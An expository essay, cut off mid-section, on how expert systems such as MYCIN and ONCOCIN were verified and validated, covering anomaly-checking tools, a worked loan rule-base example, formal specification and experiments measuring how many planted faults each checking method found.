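# How the verification and validation of expert systems failed to pass into machine learning

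## What expert systems were, how they were checked, and what losing that knowledge could mean

An expert system is a computer program that reproduces a specialist's decisions by applying knowledge that people have written down, usually as if-then rules. Much of the literature uses the wider term "knowledge-based system". In the 1980s, companies and universities built many such programs to diagnose illnesses and machine faults, configure products and give tax advice. A bad rule could lead to a bad prescription, so from the early 1980s to the late 1990s researchers developed ways to check these programs, under the name verification and validation (V&V). They held workshops and wrote checking tools, and public bodies issued guidelines. Machine learning, in which a program derives its behavior from examples, then displaced rule-based AI, and little of the earlier work on checking appears to have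 carried over. Whether that was a loss depends on what the methods were, how well they worked and how many people used them.

### A consultation with MYCIN

A team at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the team's book on the project, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base, in MYCIN, was mostly a rule base, a set of if-then rules. The inference engine is the program that applies the rules to the facts of a case and chains their conclusions. Because the two were separate, the team could add rules without rewriting the engine. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975, according to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, and almost 500 by 1978, according to an editor's note.

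Two of those rules show how MYCIN works. Suppose a laboratory has grown a bacterium from a patient's blood, and the doctor needs to choose a drug. MYCIN works backward from that goal. The choice depends on the organism's identity, so the engine retrieves the rules that conclude with an identity. One of them is RULE036, which van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints in both program code and English. If the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is bacteroides. The engine looks for those three facts and prompts the doctor for any that no other rule can supply. The doctor types in the laboratory's findings, the rule applies, and the engine adds "bacteroides, 0.6" to the facts of the case. That conclusion is the condition for RULE060, which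 recommends a choice among clindamycin (0.99), chloramphenicol (0.99), erythromycin (0.57) and two weaker candidates.

The numbers are certainty factors, which range from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The team based them loosely on probability theory, but they are not probabilities. When a rule's conditions are uncertain, the engine assigns the lowest of their values to the whole "if" part. So a doctor who is sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.7 sure that the organism is anaerobic gets a weaker conclusion about bacteroides.

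The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, dated June 1978, records the case of a 34-year-old man with meningitis. MYCIN asked 43 questions before recommending ampicillin and gentamicin, though his doctors did not use the program to treat him. Question 35 was whether he had caught the infection in the hospital, and the user typed WHY instead of answering. The program printed the rule it was trying to apply, with the name of the rule's author, and showed that five conditions were already established and the sixth was still open. For another rule, the user could call up a written justification and a reference to a medical journal. Anyone who doubted the advice could find the rule behind it and dispute it with the person who wrote it.

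A learned model contains no such sentence. *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions* (Preece et al., 2018) describes its training data as a set, usually very large, of inputs paired with outputs from earlier decisions. For MYCIN's task, each pair would join the findings from one culture to the organism that the laboratory finally identified. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers, sometimes billions of them, until the model's outputs come close to the recorded answers. Nobody writes a rule about bacteroides, so there is none to look up afterward. To test the model, developers set aside some of the labelled cases as a held-out test set, run the finished model on them and count the errors. The count estimates generalization, meaning performance on new cases from the same source as the training data. The estimate may be wrong for a hospital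 with different patients.

### Building the system right, and building the right system

The usual definitions of verification and validation come from software engineering. *Building the Right System Right*, a 1998 paper by Alun Preece, repeats two slogans of the software engineer Barry Boehm: verification is building the system right, and validation is building the right system. Verification checks whether a program meets its stated requirements, and validation checks whether it does what its users really need. Stated requirements form a specification if they define what the outputs must satisfy, independently of how the program works.

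Preece gives the example of a program that plans how to load vehicles. Its minimum requirement is that no plan may be so unbalanced that it endangers the operators, and its desired requirement is that at least 90% of the plans should come within 15% of the optimum. Suppose the developers take "optimum" to mean the fullest truck. The program passes verification because it meets both requirements and its rules contain no contradiction. But it fails validation when the crews discover that the goods for the first stop are behind the goods for the last, and they repack every truck by hand. Suppose instead that the crews are happy working from the plans, but only 85% of them come within 15% of the optimum. The program serves its users but fails verification because it misses a figure that somebody guessed at the start of the project. Preece warns that such figures are hard to set, since it may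 be very difficult to determine what an optimal load is.

The two failures are not equally serious. A system that is not built right is unlikely to be the right system, as Preece remarks, and a knowledge base that contradicts itself gives contradictory advice whatever its purpose. The faults that make a system fail verification but still let it serve its users are mostly minor, such as a missed target or a redundant rule. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) notes that a redundant rule slows a system down without necessarily causing logical problems. A verified system, by contrast, can be wrong to any degree. *Validating Underlying Knowledge*, a chapter of guidance for builders of expert systems, illustrates this with spherical geometry, which is perfectly consistent and could underlie a consistent expert system. That system would suit a long-distance navigator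 but mislead anyone with an everyday problem. Studying the rules alone could not settle whether it was valid, because that depends on who will use it and for what.

O'Keefe and O'Leary attribute the difficulty of verifying and validating an expert system to the fact that it is both software and a model of human expertise. Developers can remove the bugs from the software, but the model will never be perfect, and a fully verified program may still contain a mistaken model.

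Preece lists five common ways of checking an expert system. Experts proofread the knowledge base. Tools search it for anomalies, which are patterns, such as a contradiction or a gap, that suggest an error without proving one. Developers cross-check the design documents against each other and against the program. In principle, they can also prove mathematically that a design meets its specification, although Preece knew of few documented cases. Finally, they run test cases. Testing looks the most familiar of the five today, and O'Keefe and O'Leary already had doubts about it. They wrote that a claim that a system is "90% correct" may be meaningless, because the figure depends on which cases the testers chose. Their example is a system that predicts bankruptcies. About 95 to 98% of US firms do not go bankrupt in a given year, so a program that always answered "no" would score at least 95% and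 miss every bankruptcy.

### An unsettled vocabulary

Researchers never quite agreed on terminology. Lydiard (1992), in *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation of KBS*, found that authors used the terms interchangeably or redefined them as they went along. Lydiard's own definitions keep Boehm's slogans but put compliance with the software requirements under validation, whereas Preece puts it under verification. Preece's usage also varied between papers. Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a survey of North American work, makes validation the general term and divides it into verification tests, which return a yes or no, and evaluation tests, whose results somebody has to interpret. Hoppe and Meseguer (1993), in *VVT terminology*, proposed a common set of definitions but conceded that nobody can impose a terminology by decree.

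This matters for anyone tracing the methods into machine learning, because the terms have changed meaning, and a search for the old ones will turn up unrelated work and miss related work. O'Keefe and O'Leary discuss the percentage of correct answers under validation. A quarter of a century later, Preece and colleagues count high accuracy as verification, or building the system right, and reserve validation for the system's effect on the organization that uses it. Machine-learning researchers call a batch of examples used for tuning a model a "validation set", and this tuning need not involve any user.

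### From the first systems to statistical learning

Expert systems grew out of DENDRAL, a chemistry program that Stanford researchers began in the mid-1960s. MYCIN followed in the early 1970s, and businesses widely adopted expert systems in the 1980s. Early checks mostly tested performance. In 1979, for example, evaluators found MYCIN's advice reasonably close to that of experts at Stanford's medical center. Work on checking the rules themselves gathered pace from 1982, when *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, described a program that searched a rule base for conflicts and gaps. Regular meetings came later. *Verification and Validation of Intelligent Systems* reviews five years of workshops held under the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and a European symposium met every two years from 1991 to 1999. Preece and colleagues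 date the "AI winter", a slump in confidence and funding, from the late 1980s. They blame systems that disappointed their users despite often high technical performance, which the field would call a failure of validation. Much of the literature on verification and validation thus appeared after the commercial boom had ended. Statistical learning, which fits models to data, gained ground through the 1990s and became dominant in the 2010s with deep neural networks.

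### What "lost" could mean

People usually explain the break between the two eras in one of four ways. Some say that the researchers who knew the methods left, and that their successors came from other fields and never learned them. Others say that stigma after the AI winter kept researchers and funders away from anything resembling expert systems. Others blame benchmark culture, in which a score on a shared task with fixed test data became the accepted proof that a system works. A fourth explanation is that the meaning of correctness changed from meeting a specification to generalizing from data.

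All of these assume that there was a loss to explain, but "lost" can describe five different histories, each of which should leave different evidence.

| What "lost" could mean | Evidence to expect |
|---|---|
| Forgotten: developers used the methods, and their successors no longer knew of them | Records of routine use in the 1980s and 1990s; later work on the same problems that ignores the earlier work; failures that the old checks would have caught |
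| Never adopted: the methods stayed in research papers | Surveys in which developers of the time report doing something simpler; tools with no users outside the laboratory; official complaints about untested systems |
| Made obsolete: the methods solved a problem that learned models do not have, or need something that learned models lack, such as readable rules | A technical reason why the method cannot run on a learned model; attempts at transfer that failed |
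| Kept in another field: the methods live on where people still write rules | Working tools or standards, perhaps under another name, with people, citations or code that lead back to the original research |
| Reinvented without credit: machine-learning researchers arrived at the same method again | A later technique that works on the same principle, with no reference to the earlier one |

Today's papers would not cite a method whether it had been forgotten or never adopted, so only records from the time can distinguish the two. *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems*, a handbook from the US Federal Highway Administration, states that most expert systems were not adequately tested and that experts agreed on little about how to test them. This is some evidence that the methods were never adopted. But a testing handbook is likely to open with such a claim to show why it is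 needed, so the claim needs support from surveys of what developers actually did.

The knowledge was not completely lost. Preece published on the validation of expert systems in the 1990s, and in 2018 he and his colleagues applied the same pair of definitions to machine learning, citing O'Keefe and O'Leary. His work shows that the literature was still available to anyone who knew to look for it, although one researcher staying with the subject does not amount to a tradition.

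Reinvention is the hardest of the five to establish. A missing citation proves little when the vocabulary has changed so much, and two groups can arrive at an obvious idea separately. For example, anyone who builds a program will eventually try it on a few cases with known answers. A convincing case needs two checks that find faults in a similar way, not just checks with the same aim. The methods may also have had different fates. A tool that finds contradictory rules may be useless on a neural network but still useful to a company that writes its pricing policy as rules, while the habit of writing down what a system must never do could have lapsed in both settings.

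## Theory: how a rule base is checked for contradictions, redundancy and gaps

To find contradictory rules, a tool needs a definition of contradiction that it can apply without any knowledge of the subject. Six rules for a bank's loan decisions show what that definition has to cover.

- R1: high income gives low risk.
- R2: high income and employed gives low risk.
- R3: low risk gives approve.
- R4: high income and past default gives refuse.
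- R5: approve gives preferred customer.
- R6: preferred customer gives low risk.

The rule base takes three facts about an applicant as input: whether income is high or low, whether the applicant has a job, and whether the applicant has defaulted on an earlier loan. There are therefore eight kinds of applicant. The final outputs are "approve" and "refuse", which the developers have declared incompatible. Each of the six rules looks reasonable alone, and a loan officer who proofread the list might well accept them all.

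### Four anomalies

The early tools came with informal definitions, and in 1988 the computer scientist John Rushby complained that nobody properly understood the theory behind them. Preece and Shinghal disagreed in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* and restated the definitions in first-order logic. In their version, developers declare three things alongside the rules: the possible inputs, the goals (conclusions that the system may output) and the constraints. A constraint is a set of statements that cannot all be true, such as "male" and "pregnant", or here "approve" and "refuse". An environment, E, is any set of inputs that violates no constraint. For a rule base B, C(B, E) is the set of all conclusions that follow from the rules once the inputs in E are known.

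A rule r is redundant if deleting it changes nothing, that is, if C(B, E) = C(B without r, E) for every environment E. R2 is redundant because R1 already gives low risk to everyone with a high income, employed or not. Logicians say that R1 subsumes R2 because both rules have the same conclusion and R2 only adds a condition. A rule that can never fire is also redundant. Preece and Shinghal found one in a NASA system for diagnosing faults. It required one component to be off and another to be on, which the constraints ruled out. The rule's writer had typed "off" instead of "on".

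The definition also covers R6, though this is harder to see. R6 uses "preferred customer" to conclude only "low risk". But "preferred customer" can come only from R5, which needs "approve", which in turn needs "low risk". The system has therefore always established "low risk" before R6 can apply, so R6 never adds anything. It would add something if bank clerks could enter "preferred customer" themselves.

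A rule base is ambivalent if, for some environment E, C(B, E) contains every member of a constraint. For an applicant with a high income and a past default, R1 gives low risk and R3 gives approve, while R4 gives refuse. A British system for planning patients' care had a similar fault. For homeless patients, one rule set "going home" to "no", and another set every category of home assessment, including "going home", to "irrelevant".

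Circularity means that a conclusion depends on itself. Formally, a rule base is circular if it contains a rule r, with conclusion h, that cannot fire in some environment E but can fire given both E and h. For example, R3 cannot fire for a low-income applicant. But if its own conclusion, "approve", is added to the facts, R5 gives preferred customer, R6 gives low risk, and R3 fires. R5 and R6 behave the same way, so the three rules form a circle. An engine that works backward from its goal, as MYCIN's did, could get stuck in it. To establish whether a low-income applicant is a low risk, the engine tries R1 and R2, which fail, and then R6. R6 requires a preferred customer, which leads to R5. R5 requires approval, which leads to R3, and R3 requires the applicant to be a low risk. Some engines detect that this goal has come up before, but others loop forever.

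A rule base is deficient if there is an environment E for which C(B, E) contains no goal. All four kinds of low-income applicant are such environments. The bank has no rule for these applicants, so the system would give them no answer.

### Comparing rules in pairs and tables

The first known program to search for anomalies checked the rules of ONCOCIN, which advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on chemotherapy. Each ONCOCIN rule sets one parameter, such as the dose of a drug, in a stated context, such as a particular combination of drugs. The checker, described by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, groups the rules that set the same parameter in the same context. For each group, it makes a table of every combination of the conditions' values and enters each rule wherever it applies. Two rules that apply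 to the same combination conflict if they give different results, and one of them is redundant if they give the same result. A combination with no rule suggests a gap.

Their example has seven rules for the dose of the drug cytoxan. The dose depends on whether the blood counts call for a reduction, on the number of the current treatment cycle, and on the number of cycles since significant radiation. The rules mention only the value 1 for the two numbers, so the checker reduces each to "1" or "other", and the table has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The table showed one conflict, one redundancy and two gaps. For a gap, the program could print the missing rule in English with the dose left blank for the oncologist to fill in. Even this simple check had to take account of how the engine works. One rule overlapped with several others, but this was harmless because the rule was a default, which the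 engine tries only when the normal rules have failed.

Suwa and colleagues ran the checker at intervals while building ONCOCIN. It found rules that the oncologist had overlooked. The conflicts and redundancies generally arose because a rule had the wrong context and was therefore in the wrong table. Once, the program proposed a rule for a meaningless combination, and the team realized while discussing it that several yes/no parameters should have been a single parameter with several values.

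CHECK, a program from the aerospace company Lockheed, covered more. In *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987) list its targets, which include circular chains, conclusions that the system can never reach and values that no rule mentions. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992) explain in their survey, *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, that CHECK builds three tables, each with a row and a column for every rule. One table compares the conditions of each pair of rules, another compares their conclusions, and the third records every case in which one rule's conclusion is another rule's condition.

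CHECK would find most of the problems in the loan rules. R2 has the same conclusion as R1 and all of R1's conditions, so CHECK reports R2 as subsumed. The third table links R3 to R5, R5 to R6 and R6 back to R3, and a standard graph algorithm finds this cycle. CHECK also finds that "low income" is a declared value that no rule uses.

CHECK misses the contradiction because it reports two rules as conflicting only if their conclusions are incompatible and their conditions match. R3 and R4 have incompatible conclusions, "approve" and "refuse", but R3's only condition is low risk, whereas R4's are high income and past default. R1 connects them, but it does not conflict with R4 because "low risk" and "refuse" are not incompatible. None of the fifteen pairs that the six rules make contains the contradiction, which appears only when R1 and R3 form a chain.

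ONCOCIN's checker might report it, depending on how the developers had written the decision. If "approve" and "refuse" were separate parameters, the program would put R3 and R4 in different tables and never compare them. If they were two values of one parameter, the program would produce the first five columns of the table below. Filling in the last column requires knowledge of the other rules, because under R1, R2 and R6 risk is low exactly when income is high.

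| Risk | Income | Past default | Rules that apply | Report | Can it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Yes | R3, R4 | Conflict | Yes |
| Low | High | No | R3 | None | Yes |
| Low | Low | Yes | R3 | None | No |
| Low | Low | No | R3 | None | No |
| Not low | High | Yes | R4 | None | No |
| Not low | High | No | None | Missing rule | No |
| Not low | Low | Yes | None | Missing rule | Yes |
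| Not low | Low | No | None | Missing rule | Yes |

The conflict in the first row is real, but the program cannot establish this, because the rules that determine whether the row can occur are in the table for risk. If the bank corrected R1 and R2 so that nobody with a past default counted as a low risk, the contradiction would be gone, but the program would still report it. The sixth row is already a false alarm of this kind. Preece and colleagues describe ONCOCIN's check as limited to rules where one set of conditions contains the other. Such a check would miss the conflict in the first row, but the original definition covers any two rules that can succeed in the same situation.

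### Following the chains

KB-Reducer, which Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, avoids the problem by computing a label for each conclusion. The label lists all the minimal sets of inputs that yield the conclusion. The program can then directly compare two conclusions that look unrelated in the rules.

KB-Reducer begins by sorting the rules into levels. A rule that depends only on inputs has level 0, and any other rule is one level above the highest rule on which it depends. R1, R2 and R4 have level 0. R3 must be above R6, which must be above R5, which must be above R3, so these three rules cannot be assigned levels. KB-Reducer detects the circle this way, but then has to stop because it cannot compute labels for circular rules.

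Suppose that the developers delete R6. R3 now has level 1 and R5 has level 2, and the program can work upward:

1. R1 gives "low risk" the label {high income}.
2. R2 would add {high income, employed}. The program drops this set because {high income} is enough by itself.
3. R4 gives "refuse" the label {high income, past default}.
4. R3 passes the label of "low risk" on to "approve", which becomes {high income}.
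5. R5 passes the same label on to "preferred customer".

At step 4 the program compares "approve" with "refuse", because the developers declared them incompatible. Everything in {high income} is also in {high income, past default}, so the system also approves any applicant it refuses under R4, and KB-Reducer reports a contradiction. When it has finished all the labels, it looks for rules that were not needed for any of them and reports R2 as redundant. The original version checked for redundancy while it was still working through the labels, and the result could depend on the order of the rules. A later version corrected this flaw.

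The comparison also works when neither set contains the other. If R4 were "past default gives refuse", the labels would be {high income} and {past default}. The program would combine them and check whether a constraint rules out having both. If it found none, it would report a potential contradiction, and the bank would have to say whether such applicants exist.

Rousset's COVADIS, published in 1988, took an approach that Preece and colleagues call very similar to KB-Reducer's. Neither their account of KB-Reducer nor the example above includes a step that looks for gaps, so the gap affecting low-income applicants would go unnoticed. COVER, which Preece and his group developed at Concordia University in Montreal, added that step. It also works in the opposite direction, chaining backward from goals the developer selects to the minimal sets of inputs. Circular rules do not necessarily stop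 it.

To look for gaps, COVER generates combinations of inputs and tests whether each one could be part of a route to a goal. It starts with single inputs. "Low income" can't be part of any such route, so COVER reports it and skips all the larger combinations that contain it, which gives the bank one report about low-income applicants instead of four. COVER also combines only parameters that some rule or chain already relates. Its designers concede that it may therefore miss a gap if the developers never thought of connecting the two parameters involved. The test can also raise false alarms. No rule mentions "no past default", so COVER would presumably report it along with "low income", although high-income applicants without a default get their loans.

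EVA, Lockheed's successor to CHECK, used a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs. It took one constraint at a time and tried to prove all its members together, assuming whatever inputs the proof needed. For "approve" and "refuse", those assumptions would be high income and past default, which describe the problem applicant. To test a rule for redundancy, EVA removed it, assumed its conditions and tried to prove its conclusion from the other rules. By this test R2 is redundant but R6 is not, because no other rule leads from "preferred customer" to "low risk". R6 is redundant under Preece and Shinghal's definition, which covers only what users can actually enter, whereas EVA assumed the rule's conditions outright.

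### Why the cost grows so fast

Checking that each condition has a source and each conclusion has a use takes time proportional to the number of rules. Comparing every pair of rules takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n rules, or 124,750 for a rule base of 500, which is little work for a computer. But when a check follows chains of rules, the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the chains. Preece and Shinghal put it at b^d, where b is the average number of conditions in a rule and d is the average number of rules in a chain. With three conditions per rule, chains of four rules give 81 paths and chains of ten give 59,049.

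The labels can grow just as fast. A minimal set may contain an input, contain its negation or leave it out, so n inputs allow 3^n sets. The bank's three inputs allow 27 sets, and 25 inputs would allow about 850 billion. O'Keefe and O'Leary report that KB-Reducer took 40 seconds on 30 rules and 10 hours on 370, although Preece and colleagues give 570 rules for the 10-hour run.

Ginsberg argued that the worst case would rarely occur, because somebody would have to write rules that distinguished between all those combinations. Nobody had written a rule base nearly that large by hand. The labels for the loan rules use only two of the 27 possible sets. Searching for gaps is a more serious problem, because a table like ONCOCIN's has to include the combinations that nobody thought about. Preece and colleagues had a rule base with 49 parameters of three values each. A complete table for it would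 have about 2.4 × 10^23 entries, which COVER's shortcuts reduced to about 11,000.

Preece and Shinghal also found that chains in working systems tended to be short, so the full check was practical more often than the formula implies. Developers could reduce the computation further by dividing the rule base into parts or by limiting the size of the combinations. Preece and colleagues advised running the quicker checks first, because a single conflicting pair causes a conflict in every chain that ends with it, and a developer who starts with the chains has to read about all of those conflicts.

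If the rules may use all of first-order logic, no program can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows from them, however long it runs. The tools therefore accepted only simpler rule languages.

### When the checker is wrong, and when it has nothing to report

Suwa and colleagues' program looked for several kinds of inconsistency, but they considered only conflict a sure error. O'Keefe and O'Leary did not consider even conflict a sure error, since some commercial tools allowed conflicting rules to offer the user several conclusions.

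Developers often write subsumed rules on purpose. A Bell Canada system for diagnosing telephone faults had one rule that applied when four warning lamps were on and another that applied when three of the same four were on, with different repair instructions. COVER reported the pair. The system worked because its engine tried rules in the order they appeared and the developers had put the more specific one first, but nothing in the rule base stated that the order mattered. Preece and Shinghal suggested adding "and the fourth lamp is off" to the second rule, so that the instructions would stay correct even if someone reordered the rules. The developers left the rule alone because they did not want more complicated rules.

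Other false alarms occur because the checker lacks domain knowledge. In the same system, COVER reported a missing rule for the case in which a technician had replaced a fuse that had not blown, although nobody would do that.

Rules with numerical weights complicate matters further, and Preece and Shinghal's definitions exclude them, which leaves out MYCIN. Redundancy is more dangerous in such systems because two overlapping rules count the same evidence twice. But the expert may have intended the second rule to add a little weight, as Suwa and colleagues point out. Some weights can be checked by arithmetic. In the scheme of PROSPECTOR, a program for mineral exploration, a rule from evidence E to hypothesis H has two weights:

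S = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

N = P(not E | H) / P(not E | not H)

If E is more probable when H is true, S is greater than 1. The absence of E must then be less probable when H is true, so N is less than 1. The two weights in a rule therefore cannot both be above 1, but O'Keefe and O'Leary report that a number of published systems apparently broke such constraints.

The methods also assume that a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. A rule such as "approve unless there is evidence of a past default" breaks that assumption. In *Verification and correctness issues for nonmonotonic knowledge bases*, Antoniou extended the classification of anomalies to rules of this kind and noted that they had received little attention.

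A rule base can pass these checks and still give the wrong answers, because the program compares the rules with one another and not with sound lending practice. Suppose the bank repairs its rules by deleting R2 and R6, adding "no past default" to R1, and adding a rule that refuses applicants with low incomes. No rule now uses R5's conclusion, "preferred customer", so the bank declares it a goal. It also drops employment from the list of inputs. The checker then finds no anomalies. If the bank swapped "approve" and "refuse" throughout, the labels would be the same apart from the names, and the checker would again find nothing, although the bank would now be lending to people who have defaulted and turning away its best applicants.

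### Specifications in mathematics

To catch the exchanged words, the bank would need a specification to compare the rules with. Some researchers tried formal specification, which describes a system in mathematical language before anyone builds it. Two early examples appear in *Verification and Validation of Intelligent Systems*. Gold and Plant specified OPS5, a language for rule-based programs, in Z, a notation based on set theory. Their specification covered the framework that runs the rules. Anomaly checking assumes that this framework works correctly. Laita and colleagues developed an algebraic model of the knowledge base itself.

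The loan rules can illustrate the general idea of an algebraic model, though not the details of theirs. Let each statement be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false: h for high income, l for low risk, d for past default, a for approve and r for refuse. R1 becomes h = hl, since high income without low risk would break it. R3 becomes l = la, R4 becomes hd = hdr, and the constraint becomes ar = 0. Substituting one equation into the next gives

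hd = hdr = hldr = hladr = 0.

The rules imply that nobody has both a high income and a past default. The bank knows that such people exist, so the rules must be wrong. Ordinary algebra reveals this contradiction, which comparing the rules in pairs could not do.

By the mid-1990s, researchers had a more ambitious aim. Plant and Preece (1996), introducing a special issue on verification and validation, describe languages in which developers could specify an expert system formally and refine the specification step by step into a program. Van Harmelen and Aben used (ML)², a language designed for knowledge-based systems, while Gamble used techniques from conventional software engineering. Plant and Preece left open which suited this purpose better. They expected that an approach like van Harmelen and Aben's could produce a validated system without any testing, because each step would include validation.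 That depends on a person reading the initial specification and recognizing in it what the users asked for.

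## Experiments: how many faults the methods found

The loan rules show how a checker works, but not whether it finds anything useful in a rule base that an organization relies on. Few researchers tried to measure this. Preece's 2001 paper, *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, listed only five studies of how well the methods worked, the same five as in his 1998 paper. In some of these studies, researchers ran a tool on existing systems and looked at what it reported; in others, they planted known faults and counted how many each method found.

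### Faults in existing systems

Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five expert systems. Three were in operational use: TAPES, which recommended adhesive tapes for the manufacturer 3M; DISPLAN, which planned patients' care for the British health service; and DMS1, which diagnosed faults for Bell Canada. The other two were demonstration systems. NASA's MMU-FDIR diagnosed faults in a jet-propelled backpack for astronauts, and Concordia University's NEURON diagnosed neurological disorders. Preece later tabulated the anomalies in every system except NEURON, along with each system's size in rules or similar units.

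| System | Size | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU-FDIR | 170 | 10 | – | – | – |
| TAPES | 230 | 5 | 4 | – | 16 |
| DISPLAN | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1 | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | – | – |

The table lists 118 anomalies, with 66 in DISPLAN and only 17 in DMS1, which is more than twice DISPLAN's size. A dash may not always mean that COVER found nothing, since COVER did report a missing rule in Bell Canada's system, about a fuse that had not blown.

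Preece states that COVER found genuine and potentially serious faults in every system, but he does not say how many. Some anomalies were plainly errors, such as the NASA rule in which somebody had typed "off" for "on". Others were harmless, such as Bell Canada's overlapping rules about warning lamps. Without knowing what proportion of the anomalies were faults, a manager could not estimate how many false alarms staff would have to read for each fault they fixed.

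The full check took minutes on most of the systems and hours on DMS1. Nearly all of that time went into following chains of rules. The simplest checks took seconds. They look for conditions that nothing can satisfy, conclusions that nothing uses and inputs that no rule mentions. According to Preece's survey of North American work, these simple checks found the highest percentage of the faults. A developer could therefore have had much of the benefit without the slow analysis that researchers had worked on since 1987.

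The same survey describes similar results at Boeing, where engineers ran a later version of KB-Reducer on seven of the company's systems. They found a variety of faults, and the number of labels did not explode for any of the systems, although in theory it could have. The tool still took so much computation to run that its developers wanted a version that would recheck only what had changed.

Rushby and Crow, at the research institute SRI, compared manual testing with a simple checker on a NASA system of about 100 rules for the same astronaut backpack, and also found real faults. But Preece considered the study unreliable evidence of the methods' effectiveness, because the researchers had no control over the faults. If a tool finds six faults in a working system, those may be all of its faults or a tenth of them.

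### Faults planted on purpose

Planting the faults solves that problem because the experimenter knows the total. Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai did this in 1992 at the University of Minnesota, with a 41-rule system about the manufacture of computer chips. They introduced plausible faults at three stages: in the specification, in the design and in the finished rules. They then compared a simple anomaly checker with several manual ways of testing. In function-based testing, the tester chooses cases from what the system is supposed to do. In structure-based testing, the tester chooses cases that will make particular rules fire. Preece gives the percentage of faults that each method found:

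| Method | Specification faults | Design faults | Implementation faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly checker | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Structure-based testing | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Function-based testing | 75% | 92% | 62% |

Testing found more faults than the checker at every stage. Function-based tests did best on specification and design faults, which is plausible because those faults make the system do the wrong thing even if every rule works as its writer intended. Structure-based tests did best on faults in the rules themselves.

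Preece gave two reasons not to read this as a defeat for checkers. The system was small enough to test on every possible input, which is rarely true in industry, and the checker could compare rules only in pairs. Both reasons are sound, but they leave the result as weak evidence for either side, since nobody knows how the manual tests would have done on a system of 1,000 rules. The researchers also did not record which faults more than one method found. Zualkernan and Lin followed with a study at Penn State of tests chosen according to a system's outputs, which Preece cites in his survey but leaves out of his five.

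Planted faults also exposed the limits of ScriptGen, a tool for testing the chemotherapy adviser ONCOCIN. Shwe, Tu and Fagan described ScriptGen in 1989. It generates patient histories for ONCOCIN to process. A typical history has 20 measurements at each of 10 visits, or 200 values, which would be tedious to write by hand. ScriptGen produces groups of histories that should all lead to the same recommendation, so different recommendations within a group reveal an error. The researchers planted ten likely errors that an oncology expert had suggested, and ScriptGen's cases exposed five. Preece notes that ScriptGen cannot detect redundancy and may miss other errors where redundancy is present. If two rules set the same dose, for example, deleting one has no effect that a test could observe. He concludes that developers should run an anomaly checker before using ScriptGen.

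The best evidence for checkers came from work by the contractor SAIC for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the electricity industry's research institute. Miller, Hayes and Mirsky planted faults in two expert systems from the nuclear industry and asked groups of developers and subject experts to find them. Some groups read the rules unaided, while others used VERITE, an enhanced version of COVER, or MetaCheck, a simulation of an improved VERITE that had not been built. Preece reports that groups with a tool found almost twice as many faults as those without, in 18% less time and with half as many false reports. They found 59% of the planted faults with VERITE and 69% with MetaCheck, which implies that the unaided groups found about a third.

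This experiment measured what people achieved with the tool, so the time they wasted on false alarms counted against it. It also used a realistic comparison, because proofreading was the most common method among developers. But it did not include testing, which had beaten the checker at Minnesota.

*Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* (Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, 1997) compared checkers with a testing tool on a system of realistic size. The system, GIBUS, was developed for the European Space Agency and has 207 rules. It monitors the batteries that power a satellite while it is in the Earth's shadow. Excessive discharge shortens a battery's life and in extreme cases can destroy the satellite. Different people prepared three faulty copies of GIBUS, each with about 25 faults, such as typing errors, wrong numbers, exchanged conditions and missing rules. They took care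 to choose the faults without regard to what the tools could detect.

SACCO, which looks for conflicts and redundancy, found at least 35% of the faults in every copy. COCTO, which looks for gaps, found at least 27%. SYCOJET, which generates test cases, also led the researchers to at least 27%, although its cases exercised no more than 46% of the rules. Together the three tools found at least 61%. Fewer than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool, so a developer who dropped any of the three would have missed some faults.

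The experiment gave the tools advantages they would not have in a real project. Preece and colleagues had no access to GIBUS's experts, so they used the original version as a substitute. If SACCO reported an anomaly that was also in the original, they dismissed it as harmless. They also used the original to determine which attributes should be inputs and outputs, and to get the correct answers for the test cases. A developer would have no correct copy to consult and would have to investigate every report. The researchers recognized that using the original this way could introduce bias.

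By 1999 planting faults was known as mutation testing, a term borrowed from software engineering. *The 5th European Symposium on Validation and Verification of Knowledge Based Systems* (Coenen, 1999) describes a talk by Frode Høgberg of the Norwegian certification company Det Norske Veritas. Høgberg wanted to know which conventional software methods would work on the rule-based components of larger programs. His framework plants faults in a sample rule base through small changes called mutations, then applies each method to see whether it finds them. He demonstrated it on one system, and his colleague Anca Vermesan told the audience that it gave only a qualitative result.

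Someone in the audience asked whether the framework checked every line of the system. Trevor Bench-Capon, of the University of Liverpool, replied that this would not be enough, since a rule can run and still be wrong. Suppose the bank's rules should treat an income above $50,000 as high, but a mutation changes the figure to $60,000. A test applicant with an income of $80,000 makes the rule run and gets the right answer, so the fault shows up only if a test includes an applicant whose income is between the two figures.

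### Choosing test cases and judging the answers

Expert systems usually have far more possible test cases than experts have time to judge. Preece cites an estimate of about 900 paths through MYCIN's rules, from an average of 5.5 branches at each of four levels (5.5^4 ≈ 915). In parts of ONCOCIN, the minimum number of paths rose from 30 to 8,163 when the number of rules increased from 4 to 29.

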